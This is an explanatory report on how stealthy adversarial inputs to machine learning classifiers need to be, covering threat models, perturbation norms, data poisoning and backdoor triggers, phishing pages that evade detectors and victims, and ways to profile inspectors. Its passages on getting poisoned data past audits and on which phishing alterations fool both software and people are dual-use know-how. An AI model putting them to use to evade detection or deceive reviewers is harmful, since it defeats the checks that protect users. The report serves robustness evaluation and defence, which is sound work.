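# Stealth requirements for adversarial inputs to machine learning systems

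## Adversarial inputs and the chance to inspect them

An adversarial input is one designed to make a machine learning system fail. A photograph with slightly altered colours can make an image recognition program report the wrong object, and an email padded with harmless words can get past a spam filter. Attackers make such inputs for gain, while researchers make them to measure robustness, which is how well a system keeps working under attack. Researchers often claim that their attacks are also stealthy, meaning that people would not notice anything odd. How much this matters depends on whether anyone would inspect the input, what they would see, and when.

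Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial input broadly as one that an adversary supplies to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. For instance, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an "adversarial example" (the usual term in research papers) as a natural-looking input that results from a small change to a real one, and adds that the two can look identical to a person. The broad definition is more useful for deciding whether an attack needs stealth at all, because the narrow one already includes stealth. Under the broad definition, the change to an existing input is called a perturbation, and it is only one way of making an adversarial input.

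### Classifiers and the ways to attack them

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines a classifier as a function from a list of features to 0 or 1. In a spam filter, the features might record which words a message contains, and 1 means spam. An image classifier works on pixel values. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the program receives a list of 120,000 numbers and outputs one label out of perhaps a thousand.

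Developers train the model to connect the numbers to the label instead of writing the rule by hand. They show it many labelled examples and adjust its internal parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right label. Inference is the stage after training, when the model processes new inputs.

Attackers can act during training or at inference. In a training-time attack, also known as poisoning, they tamper with the data from which the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an attack on a spam filter that, after training on the attacker's messages, gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam. In an inference-time attack, or evasion, attackers leave the model unchanged and manipulate only its inputs. Some attacks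 need both stages. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, gives the example of a network with a hidden backdoor that labels a specially marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

The difference between poisoning and inference-time attacks matters for stealth because a poisoner has to get past whoever checks the data set, while an inference-time attacker has to get past the person or system that looks at that one input.

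Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and its training data. A black-box attacker has neither and can only submit inputs and observe the answers, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. White-box tests are harsher, and Biggio and Roli recommend them for estimating the worst case. Lowd and Meek thought perfect knowledge was unrealistic for spammers and studied one who could only send test messages to the filter. Papers use these labels differently, which makes results harder to compare. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls query-based attacks "gray-box" and uses "black-box" only for attackers who cannot query the target at all.

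An attacker without any access can still build a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the result carries over to the target. It often does, at least in part. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several small networks to read handwritten digits. Inputs designed against a network with 200 units in each of its two hidden layers also fooled a network with 100 units per layer in 20.3% of cases, whereas random noise of a larger average size fooled neither. Access also affects stealth, because repeated queries leave a trail. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban an uploader at the first prohibited picture, and an attack that needs hundreds of tries would then fail, however innocent the final image looks.

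### The standard problem and its norms

Most robustness evaluations of image classifiers pose the same mathematical problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is a clean image, y is its correct label, and δ is the perturbation, a list of changes with one entry for each value in the image. L is the loss, so a large L(x + δ, y) means the model's output for the altered image is badly wrong. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ as a single number, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the evaluator allows. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers. Under them, the attacker receives x at random from the data instead of choosing it, and the evaluator reports how often the model mislabels the altered images.

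The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and minimises the loss for that label instead. Both problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, so evaluators rely on approximate searches, and a failed search does not prove that no adversarial input exists. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than first reported.

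Three norms are the most common. The L0 norm is the number of entries that change. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single entry.

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8 steps in either direction. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and evaluators usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green and 192 to 208 in blue. A value of 250 can go down to 242 but up only to 255, because the result must be a valid image.

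Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. The table compares two perturbations of the 200 by 200 photograph, with colour values on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Every colour value moves by 8 steps | 39 black pixels turn white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 120,000 | 117 |
| L2 | 10.87 | 10.82 |
| L∞ | 0.031 (8/255) | 1 |

The two are practically the same size by the L2 norm. The 39 white pixels are the largest possible change by L∞ but a tiny one by L0. Some papers calculate L0 by counting altered pixels instead of altered values, which would give 39 instead of 117, so a stated budget should include its unit as well as its norm.

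A perturbation size also needs to be reported with the scale of the pixel values. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's label for a photograph with ε = 0.007. They explain that this was the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step would be about 0.004.

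Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such slight changes have any effect by using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by εmn. The L∞ size of the perturbation is still only ε, but the shift grows with n. For 120,000 values and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 3,765 times m, the same as moving 3,765 values of average weight through their entire range. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though more complicated, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Other researchers have disputed parts of that explanation.

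The formula has no term for a human observer, but evaluators still treat ε as a proxy for visibility. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely known attack toolkit, describes a larger ε as making misclassification more likely and the change easier for a human to detect. This is reasonable as a rough tendency, although norms match human perception poorly.

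### Where the demand for small changes came from

Attackers had reasons to keep their changes small well before anyone required those changes to be invisible. In the early 2000s, spammers were adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up words typical of spam with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this as a game in which each change has a cost, and the spammer alters a message only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting it through. Spammers stop editing when the message no longer helps to sell the product, and the cost does not depend on whether a reader would be suspicious.

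Lowd and Meek defined the cost as a weighted sum of the differences between the message sent and the ideal sales pitch. Removing the product's name would add more to the cost than removing most other words. If all words weigh the same, the cost is the number of words added, removed or disguised, which is an L0 norm. The formula was already close to the later budget, but it measured lost sales, and the recipient could easily see the odd words. From 2005, spammers put their text into attached images and, once filters caught up, covered those images in visible random noise.

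Invisible changes came out of research on how neural networks represent images, not research on how criminals evade them. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would give an image a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see substantial changes to the objects or the background, but the resulting pictures seemed unaltered. In one set of examples the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or between one and two steps out of 255 per colour value. Szegedy and colleagues offered the pictures as evidence that the changes were hard to see, but did not test this with human viewers.

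A year later Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the budget and looked for the most damaging perturbation within it, which is the standard form of the problem today. They argued for an L∞ bound on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore such differences too. That argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest step such an image can record, and it did not cover their own experiments either. On handwritten digits they allowed ε = 0.25, about 64 steps, and one simple classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. They justified this budget by saying that people can still read digits altered that much. Staying legible is a much weaker requirement than going unnoticed, but ε came to be used for both.

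Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 critique by Gilmer and colleagues, which recalls that the norm-bounded problem was meant as a toy problem that was easy to score and perhaps a first step towards harder ones. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial inputs should be minimally perturbed. The smallest change that fools a network shows how sensitive it is, but a real attacker would rather use the full perturbation budget to make the wrong answer as certain as possible. For security assessments, Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting the model's performance over a range of budgets.

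### One photograph in three settings

An attacker can alter a photograph of their own face so that a face recognition model matches it to someone else, such as an account holder. The model makes the same error wherever the attacker submits the picture, but the inspector and the reference vary. The inspector is any person or program that examines the input and could flag it, and the reference is whatever the inspector can compare the input with. Stealth is the degree to which a stated inspector fails to tell adversarial inputs from clean ones, so it is undefined without an inspector.

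Suppose the photograph goes to an unattended terminal and nobody looks at it, then or later. The attacker can cover it in garish patterns, and no one will object if the match succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues, who sort the constraints on attackers into five kinds, describe a comparable case in which a thief steals a smartphone that unlocks by face. The thief is alone with the phone and can hold up anything to it. An evaluation that limited this attacker to a perturbation of 8/255 would leave out most of what the attacker could do and make the system look safer than it is.

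On a platform with human moderators, the same photograph appears in a queue with thousands of others. The moderators have never seen the attacker's original file, so they cannot compare the two, but they can notice a picture that looks tampered with. The photograph therefore has to be non-suspicious, meaning it passes as an ordinary upload. A strong colour filter might well pass because many people use them, even though it changes most colour values by far more than 8 steps. A faint but regular pattern across the forehead might not pass, because it could look like tampering.

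An attacker faces a harder problem when inputs are archived, and a smaller ε does not solve it. An auditor may open the record months later and find the photograph, the name that the model returned and perhaps a genuine picture of the account holder. If the auditor also has the original file, a program can subtract one image from the other and reveal a change of a single step. But the auditor may not need the original, because the photograph shows one person and the record names another. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about a proposed attack in which a doctored cheque leads a bank's software to read a larger amount. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch, and the payment will be reversed sooner. A clean-looking picture is then a disadvantage to the attacker because it makes the error easy to see. The attacker has to hide the wrong decision from the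 auditor, which matters more if the goal is to keep an account than to enter a building once, because the account can still be taken back after the audit.

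## Deciding whether the attacker needs to hide

The altered photograph needed a different evaluation at the unattended terminal, in the moderators' queue and in the archive. Sorting attacks by what the attacker is free to change helps in choosing an evaluation for a new system. Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five cases, which differ in who picks the starting point (the input before the attack) and in what the attacker must preserve.

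| Case | Who picks the starting point | What must survive | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Someone else, or chance | Everything a person can perceive | No convincing one known in 2018 |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Someone else, or chance | What the input shows | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The appearance of an ordinary input | Voice assistant with people in the room; guarded entrance with face recognition |
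| Content-constrained input | The attacker | A message or a function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Stolen phone that unlocks by face |

An attacker who has to start from a particular input may still have no reason to hide the changes. Suppose someone wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and a program compares streams with the copyrighted original and shuts down the copies. The pirate can't substitute another match, but he can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. His viewers will notice and won't care, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues point out that pirates were already doing this sort of thing. The researchers put a much nastier attack in the same category, in which someone posts compromising pictures of a person and tries to get them past a filter. The victim has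 to remain recognisable, but the picture can be obviously doctored.

In the non-suspicious case, the attacker can start from any input, but the result must not seem suspicious to a person who notices it. One scenario is a voicemail or television advertisement that makes a voice assistant unlock a security system. Stealth matters here only if a person is in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. A spoken confirmation would alert the person anyway, so an attacker willing to accept one would have little reason to disguise the audio.

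The guarded entrance is similar. A group of people are banned from a building, cameras are set up to detect their faces, and guards patrol the area. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they check that everyone's face is visible and watch for strange behaviour. Any member of the group can try to enter in any disguise that passes for a real and mostly uncovered face. The disguise can differ from the wearer's own face by any amount, because the guards never see that face. Without the guards, the attack becomes unconstrained, like the one on the stolen phone.

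Spammers and malware authors have more freedom in how their inputs look, but the inputs must still work. A spam image must deliver its advertisement, and malware must run. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a perturbation.

### Starting from the people who might see the input

Some attacks fit more than one case. A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords. Its content is constrained because it needs a working form, and it also has to look genuine to the victim. Gilmer and colleagues give no procedure for classifying such attacks, but their scenarios suggest three questions.

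1. Will a person see or hear the input in time to spoil the attack? This includes people who see it after the model has acted, if they can still reverse the decision. If there is no such person, the evaluation should not limit how strange the input looks. It may still have to carry a payload or get past a detection program.
2. Is that person an opponent of the attacker, an accomplice or indifferent? Guards and moderators are opponents, and so is a phishing victim, who would leave the page on realising what it was. For them the input has to be at least non-suspicious. The boxing viewers are accomplices, and for them it only has to remain useful. Indifferent people need to understand the content if the attack depends on it, and the evaluator should consider whether they might report it.
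3. Does the attacker have an original to preserve, and can an opponent compare the input with it? The requirement gets close to indistinguishability only if both are true. An attacker who can choose another starting point can avoid the comparison.

Several people may see the same input, and the attack has to get past everyone who could stop it. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver cannot alter the plate freely, even though the camera works automatically, because the police may stop the car for some other reason and notice obvious tampering. If the camera reads someone else's number, that person can challenge the fine, and a human reviewer will then look at the picture. A clean-looking plate makes it easier for the reviewer to see that the camera misread it. The driver is better off using something like mud, which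 looks accidental and makes the plate unreadable to both people and software.

A small change in the setting can also change the answers. Suppose the face recognition system at the entrance admits only people on an approved list, so the attacker has to impersonate one of them. Researchers had demonstrated an attack on face recognition with specially made glasses, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that a good prosthetic disguise would be preferable, since it could also fool a guard who compares the visitor with the picture the system returns. If the guard doesn't compare them, the visitor again only has to look unremarkable to the guard.

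### Does anyone need an indistinguishable change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that someone would want to attack and where the attack would fail unless the changed input was indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling example. They found many attackers who would benefit from being harder to notice but could still succeed if they were noticed a little more.

Researchers' most common example was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that anyone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of a different sign. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any angle, whereas subtle alterations may not. In their view, even the altered signs in a well-known physical experiment were far from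 subtle.

A second argument doesn't depend on what attackers find easy. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the signs they should have, and no detector recognises every sign. The designers of a self-driving car therefore have to make it safe when the detector misses a stop sign, because otherwise the car is dangerous even without an attacker. Once they have done that, a subtle attack gains little, even if someone finds an easy way to carry it out.

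Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. This attack meets even the strictest requirement that changes be invisible, because the input has not been changed. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary data and was therefore open to this attack, and many defences against small perturbations increased the error rate on such data.

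Goodfellow takes a different view of such errors in a separate subsection of the paper. He argues that it matters for security whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other models. Errors caused by small perturbations often meet these conditions, while a chance mistake on a clean picture may not. This is a good reason to take small perturbations more seriously than their rarity in ordinary data would suggest, but it doesn't explain why the attacker should have to keep perturbations small.

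Restricting attacks to small perturbations can badly distort an evaluation. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which was designed for an L∞ budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When they changed only background pixels, without trying to hide the changes, the digits stayed legible but the defended model got every one wrong. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This needed no access to the model's internals and caused an error after a median of six queries. A defence that holds within a small budget may therefore offer no protection against visible changes, which many attackers would be content to use.

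### What subtlety is worth

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still prefer a subtle change because it can be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. A fallen stop sign is obvious to the next driver and might be standing again the same day, while a few odd stickers could stay up for months. The extra time could matter a lot to an attacker who wants to keep using the same trick, but it makes no difference to one who wants to cause a single crash.

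Neither longer use nor deniability requires the input to match an original. The stickers last because they look like ordinary vandalism, and an attacker can deny responsibility for anything that might have happened by accident. The evaluator can report both next to the success rate, as benefits that increase as the attack becomes less suspicious. A strict limit on visibility would exclude attacks that work once and get noticed, even though one success may be all the attacker wants.

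Small perturbations are also worth studying even if no attacker would use them. They show that a model has learned something different from what its developers intended, and why this happens is an open research problem. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a picture whose classification changes from cat to guacamole. The speaker calls this "not a real threat" but says that it points to something fundamental about all machine learning models. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Goodfellow similarly describes research on small perturbations as basic research that may later have implications for security. A result within a small budget can therefore be good science even if a bank or a carmaker can't use it to judge how safe its system is.

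The distinction matters for budgets in the ordinary sense too, since robustness is expensive. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They compare the expected costs of the two kinds of model. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and their equation gives the robust model the same error rate on attacks as on everything else. If an attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models break even at

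z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers send 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at most 0.95 percentage points lower. This limit assumes that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues recognise that an attack can do far more harm than an honest error, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach, but they still conclude that most applications may have no immediate need for robust models.

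### Image cloaks

The search for a compelling case began in 2018, and image cloaks have since become a better candidate than the stop sign. A cloak is a perturbation that people add to their own pictures to keep models from learning from them. Glaze, a program from the University of Chicago, alters digital artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns a different style from the one people see. In this report's terms, the artist is the attacker and the cloak is a training-time attack, although most people would call it self-defence.

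Artists who use a cloak want the published picture to look like the one they painted. They can't start from a different picture, and they have the original for comparison. This is closer to the indistinguishable case than any of the 2018 scenarios, so a tight limit on visible change is a reasonable part of the evaluation.

The artist, however, is on the attacker's side, and the public has usually never seen the uncloaked version. Neither would stop the attack on noticing a faint texture. The artist's standards limit how visible the change can be, and some artists might accept a visible change in return for better protection. The opponent is whoever collects the training data, and with millions of pictures to process, they are more likely to use a program than to look at each one. A cloak can therefore be invisible to every visitor to the artist's website and still fail because a program detects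 or removes it. So cloaks fit better as content-preserving perturbations, with the artist as a very demanding judge. Small changes matter in practice for cloaks, but cloaks are not quite the example that Gilmer and colleagues were looking for.

### What attackers have done in practice

Evidence from real attacks mostly supports the view that attackers hide only as much as they have to. The largest collection of altered images comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), which studied sexual images that advertisers used to promote illicit products on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that prohibited such images. Among 4,042,698 pictures downloaded in 2018, the researchers found 4,353, or roughly one in 930, that contained contact details and explicit content but evaded at least one of four widely used detectors.

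The alterations were easy to see. Of the images, 48.9% had added noise, 34.8% had something covering part of the picture, 24.9% were rotated and 19.0% were blurred. Many combined several techniques. Although the techniques were crude, 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. The intended customers were accomplices in the sense used above, since they only had to recognise what was on offer and read the contact details.

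The advertisers could also easily repost images instead of making them last longer. One picture appeared 4,171 times from 251 accounts. The researchers designed their program to revisit forums constantly because users reported such images and moderators deleted them, so people evidently noticed them. Across the two platforms, the advertisers used 1,676 legitimate accounts that they had taken over. With enough stolen accounts, it may not matter much if any one picture disappears quickly.

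Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for nearly imperceptible perturbations by looking for explicit images that seemed unaltered but that all four detectors missed. They found none, even when they included images without promotional information. This is fairly good evidence that the collection contained none, because a person would easily notice an explicit image that looked untouched and had passed four detectors. But the search covered only images in which the researchers' own software had recognised explicit content. That software found 85% of the relevant images in a test, and the search would have missed any perturbation that also fooled it.

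Phishing is a harder test of the claim because the person looking at the page is the attacker's opponent. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of a security company whose detector analyses screenshots of webpages. The gradients in the title show how a model's loss would change with each input value, and most attacks in research papers rely on them. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages that imitated, or might have imitated, the 40 most targeted domains. It scored 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to review about 4,600 of these screenshots to collect 100 that might be adversarial inputs.

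The methods in those 100 pages were simple:

- 25 changed the style of the company's name
- 23 had a blurry logo
- 20 used cropping
- 16 left out the company's name altogether

The categories overlap, and several rarer tricks make up the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers use low-effort methods that are unlikely to come from gradient calculations, though they say they cannot be certain, since only the attacker knows how a particular page was made.

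The sampling method is a larger problem. The researchers started from pages on which the detector was uncertain, which excluded any page it confidently classified as safe. They then selected pages by eye, which would tend to miss changes that people can't see. The study shows that visible tricks were common enough to find and often caused the detector trouble, but it can't establish how many invisible ones there were.

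Other records contain little evidence of real attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures that then held more than 1,600 entries, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In slides on the paper, Apruzzese (2023) reports that none of these results was evidence of a real incident caused by the kind of adversarial example studied in research. A database of reported failures would miss attacks that nobody discovered. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about the lack of real incidents for programs that detect network intrusions, and adds that outsiders normally can't see such a model's gradients or query it. The paper argues from what is practical and reports no new cases from the field.

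Attacks can be stealthy without using gradients, so a low rate of gradient attacks does not imply a low rate of stealthy ones. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues also describe, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners used their expertise in how webpages work to rewrite the underlying code. Even extensive changes could be invisible to visitors, who see the page and not its code.

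Attackers may also need to hide more than the input. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook checks whether software is performing an action automatically, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a normal user's account. Facebook analyses the content of a post in the last of four layers. An attacker whose picture looks innocent can still fail because the account posts too fast, and often can't tell which layer stopped the attack.

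In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) studied what phishing victims notice by surveying 470 people in the United States. Each participant rated screenshots of 15 webpages, seven of them legitimate. For half of the participants, the remaining eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, four were pages the researchers had altered to evade a detector they had built, and four came from the collection of 100 described above. All participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

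| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, without perturbation | 51% |
| From real attackers, with evasive changes | 63% |
| Altered by the researchers: typos | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: footer images, visible password or new background | 50–56% |

Participants also mistook 12% to 14% of the legitimate pages for phishing. The three alterations in the last row had no statistically significant effect on recognition, so an attacker could use them against the detector and lose few or no victims, but typos were a poor trade-off. The real attackers' pages also fooled participants less often than ordinary phishing pages did, which suggests that phishers may give up some victims to get past the software. That comparison is weaker, however, because those pages came from a different collection and covered only eight of the 15 brands.

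Among the participants' explanations that the researchers could classify, only 4% of those about pages with a new background mentioned the background, whereas 74% of those about pages with typos mentioned the typos. Yet a new background changes far more of the screen than a few misspelt words do. A perturbation budget measured in changed pixels would have allowed the typos and ruled out the background, although the background was a much better choice for an attacker who needed to fool both the detector and the victim.

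## Recording who can inspect the input, when and against what

Phishers have to get past both a detector and a victim. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on models that process images and text together, defines stealth as evading both human observers and defence mechanisms. Attackers may well want to evade both, but an evaluator can't test the two at once, because people and programs look at different things and have different amounts of time. A threat model therefore needs a separate profile for each inspector.

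### The inspector's profile

Seven questions cover most of what affects the result.

1. Is the inspector a person or a program? For a program, the profile should also state what it reads, since some programs examine the input and others examine the model.
2. What reference does the inspector have: the original, similar clean inputs or nothing?
3. How much time does the inspector spend on each item? When Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, asked computer science students to inspect images, the median time was 91 seconds for 20 pairs and 66 seconds for 20 single images. An analyst who spends an hour on one picture is a very different inspector.
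4. What share of the inputs does the inspector examine?
5. Does the inspector know that an attack is likely? A warned person looks harder and may also flag more clean inputs.
6. Does the inspection come before or after the model acts?
7. What does a flag lead to? A moderator might delete one picture or close the whole account.

The table shows who can inspect the input, when and against what in two invented examples. One is a set of 50,000 photographs of traffic signs that a company has bought to train a classifier. The other is an entrance with face recognition and a guard. The company checks its files using hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents that change if even a single pixel changes.

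| Question | Sign photographs: auditor | Sign photographs: file check | Entrance: guard | Entrance: log reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person or program | Person | Program that reads files | Person | Person |
| Reference | Similar clean photographs | Hashes from the day of delivery | Nothing | Stored picture of the person the system named |
| Time per item | 3 seconds | Under a second | A few seconds | Several minutes |
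| Share examined | 2% | All | Nearly all | Disputed entries only |
| Warned | Yes | Not applicable | Only about covered faces | Yes, by the complaint |
| Before or after the model acts | Before training | Before training | Before the door opens | Days later |
| What a flag leads to | Removal of the photograph | Restoration of the file | Questions at the door | Loss of access |

The file check examines every photograph, but it only catches changes made after delivery. If the seller altered a photograph beforehand, its hash will match. The log reviewer has a better reference than the guard but checks only after the visitor has been inside. An attack could easily get past only two of these four inspectors.

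### Training data and live inputs

Auditors of training data can take weeks, sort the pictures by label and go back to anything that looks odd. But at the students' pace of about 3.3 seconds per picture, looking once at all 50,000 photographs would take 46 hours, and looking once at the 1.35 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection, would take more than 1,200 hours. Auditors are therefore likely to look at a sample.

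Suppose the seller has poisoned 150 of the 50,000 photographs, or 0.3%. The auditor looks at 1,000 at random, flags 20% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The sample will contain three poisoned photographs on average, and the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)^150 ≈ 45%

The auditor will also flag about 50 clean photographs, so even if the audit catches a poisoned one, someone still has to pick it out from among them.

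Someone present at inference may have no backlog of inputs to check, but may get only one brief look at each, perhaps while doing another job. If the system keeps a log, a later reviewer has more time. A program can also monitor the sequence of queries instead of judging each one alone.

Backdoor attacks can face inspection at both stages. The attacker makes the model give a chosen target label whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. Early attackers put a visible patch on training pictures from other classes and changed the pictures' labels to the target. Later triggers were much harder to see, but Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, point out that the wrong labels could still expose these pictures. For example, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is an obvious error even if the trigger is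 invisible.

This led to "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. But the model can then learn to recognise a speed-limit sign from the sign itself and ignore the trigger. When Xiang and colleagues applied an old patch attack to correctly labelled pictures only, it succeeded in 6% of cases on average across six small data sets. More effective versions also make the altered pictures harder to classify, so that the model has to rely on the trigger.

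Some attackers go further and keep the trigger out of the training pictures. They alter target-class pictures so slightly that these still look normal, but the model represents them internally much like pictures of another class with the trigger on them. The trigger first appears at inference, so the auditor can't find it in the training data, and the person most likely to notice it may be a guard who has never seen that data.

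In other attacks, the trigger is present in training but much weaker than at inference. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured one such attack, Narcissus, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images. Its largest change to a colour value was about 16 steps out of 255 in the training images and about 48 at inference. A researcher who measured only the training images would report a maximum change about one third as large as the one at inference.

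A poisoner also has to pass checks that don't involve looking at pictures. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) describes an attacker who breaks into a company's computers and tries to ruin a classifier by replacing its training set with an altered copy. The copy must have the same number of pictures in each class as the original. Counts are easy to check and developers often do so, so a class that shrank from 5,000 pictures to 4,800 would look suspicious before anyone opened a file.

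Matching counts are not enough for stealth. An attacker could swap pictures between classes, which keeps every count the same and changes no pixels, but then some cats would be labelled "dog". Zahálka tried such swaps for comparison and considers them visually conspicuous. Trainwreck instead keeps each image's label and limits each perturbation to an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Zahálka treats these conditions as sufficient for stealth and did not test it with viewers or detectors. Zahálka also recommends keeping a clean copy of the data and comparing hashes, which would expose the attack immediately. The developers who read the test results are inspectors too. Poisoning every training picture cut one network's accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from 90% to 11%, barely better than guessing. Developers would certainly notice this drop, though they might not suspect the data. The attacker can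 poison a smaller share to make the drop look like an ordinary training mistake, but the attack had little effect when less than half of the pictures were poisoned.

### The inspector's advantage

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, define stealth with a concept from cryptography, the distinguisher. This is a function D that takes an input x and returns 1 to flag it or 0 to let it pass. It can stand for a person, a program or a whole review process. If A is the set of adversarial inputs and B the set of clean ones, the quantity of interest is

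ζ = | P(D(x) = 1 for x drawn from A) − P(D(x) = 1 for x drawn from B) |

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false alarm rate. The inspector's advantage is the difference between them, without the absolute value. Suppose two moderators each look at 200 adversarial pictures and 1,000 clean ones.

| Moderator | Adversarial pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Advantage |
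|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 (30%) | 250 (25%) | 5 points |
| Ben | 24 (12%) | 20 (2%) | 10 points |

Anna catches more than twice as many adversarial pictures as Ben, but mainly because she flags more pictures overall. Ben is better at telling adversarial pictures from the rest. In the study by Liu and colleagues, false alarm rates ranged from 5% with the original alongside to 24% with no reference.

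A third moderator might flag 10% of the adversarial pictures and 30% of the clean ones, perhaps because the attack makes pictures look smoother. The advantage is then −20 percentage points, and ζ, its absolute value, is 0.2. Using the absolute value makes sense if someone could notice the pattern and reverse the moderator's verdicts. Until someone does, the pattern benefits the attacker, so an evaluator should report the sign too.

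An advantage of zero can also result from an inspector who makes no effort, since flagging everything or nothing gives an advantage of zero against any attack. The same problem affects norms, which Fenaux and Kerschbaum count as approximations of a human-like distinguisher. A rule that flags only changes above 8/255 will never flag an attack that stays within that budget, so ζ is zero by construction. Trainwreck's claim to stealth partly depends on a rule like this.

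Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider ζ = 0 too strict for practical use and propose a looser definition, under which an input is stealthy if ζ is of the order of log(n)/n or smaller, where n is the number of inputs in A and B together. The definition classifies a single input, but nothing in it depends on that input. If 190 of the 200 adversarial pictures are flawless and ten have garish stripes, all 200 are classified the same way.

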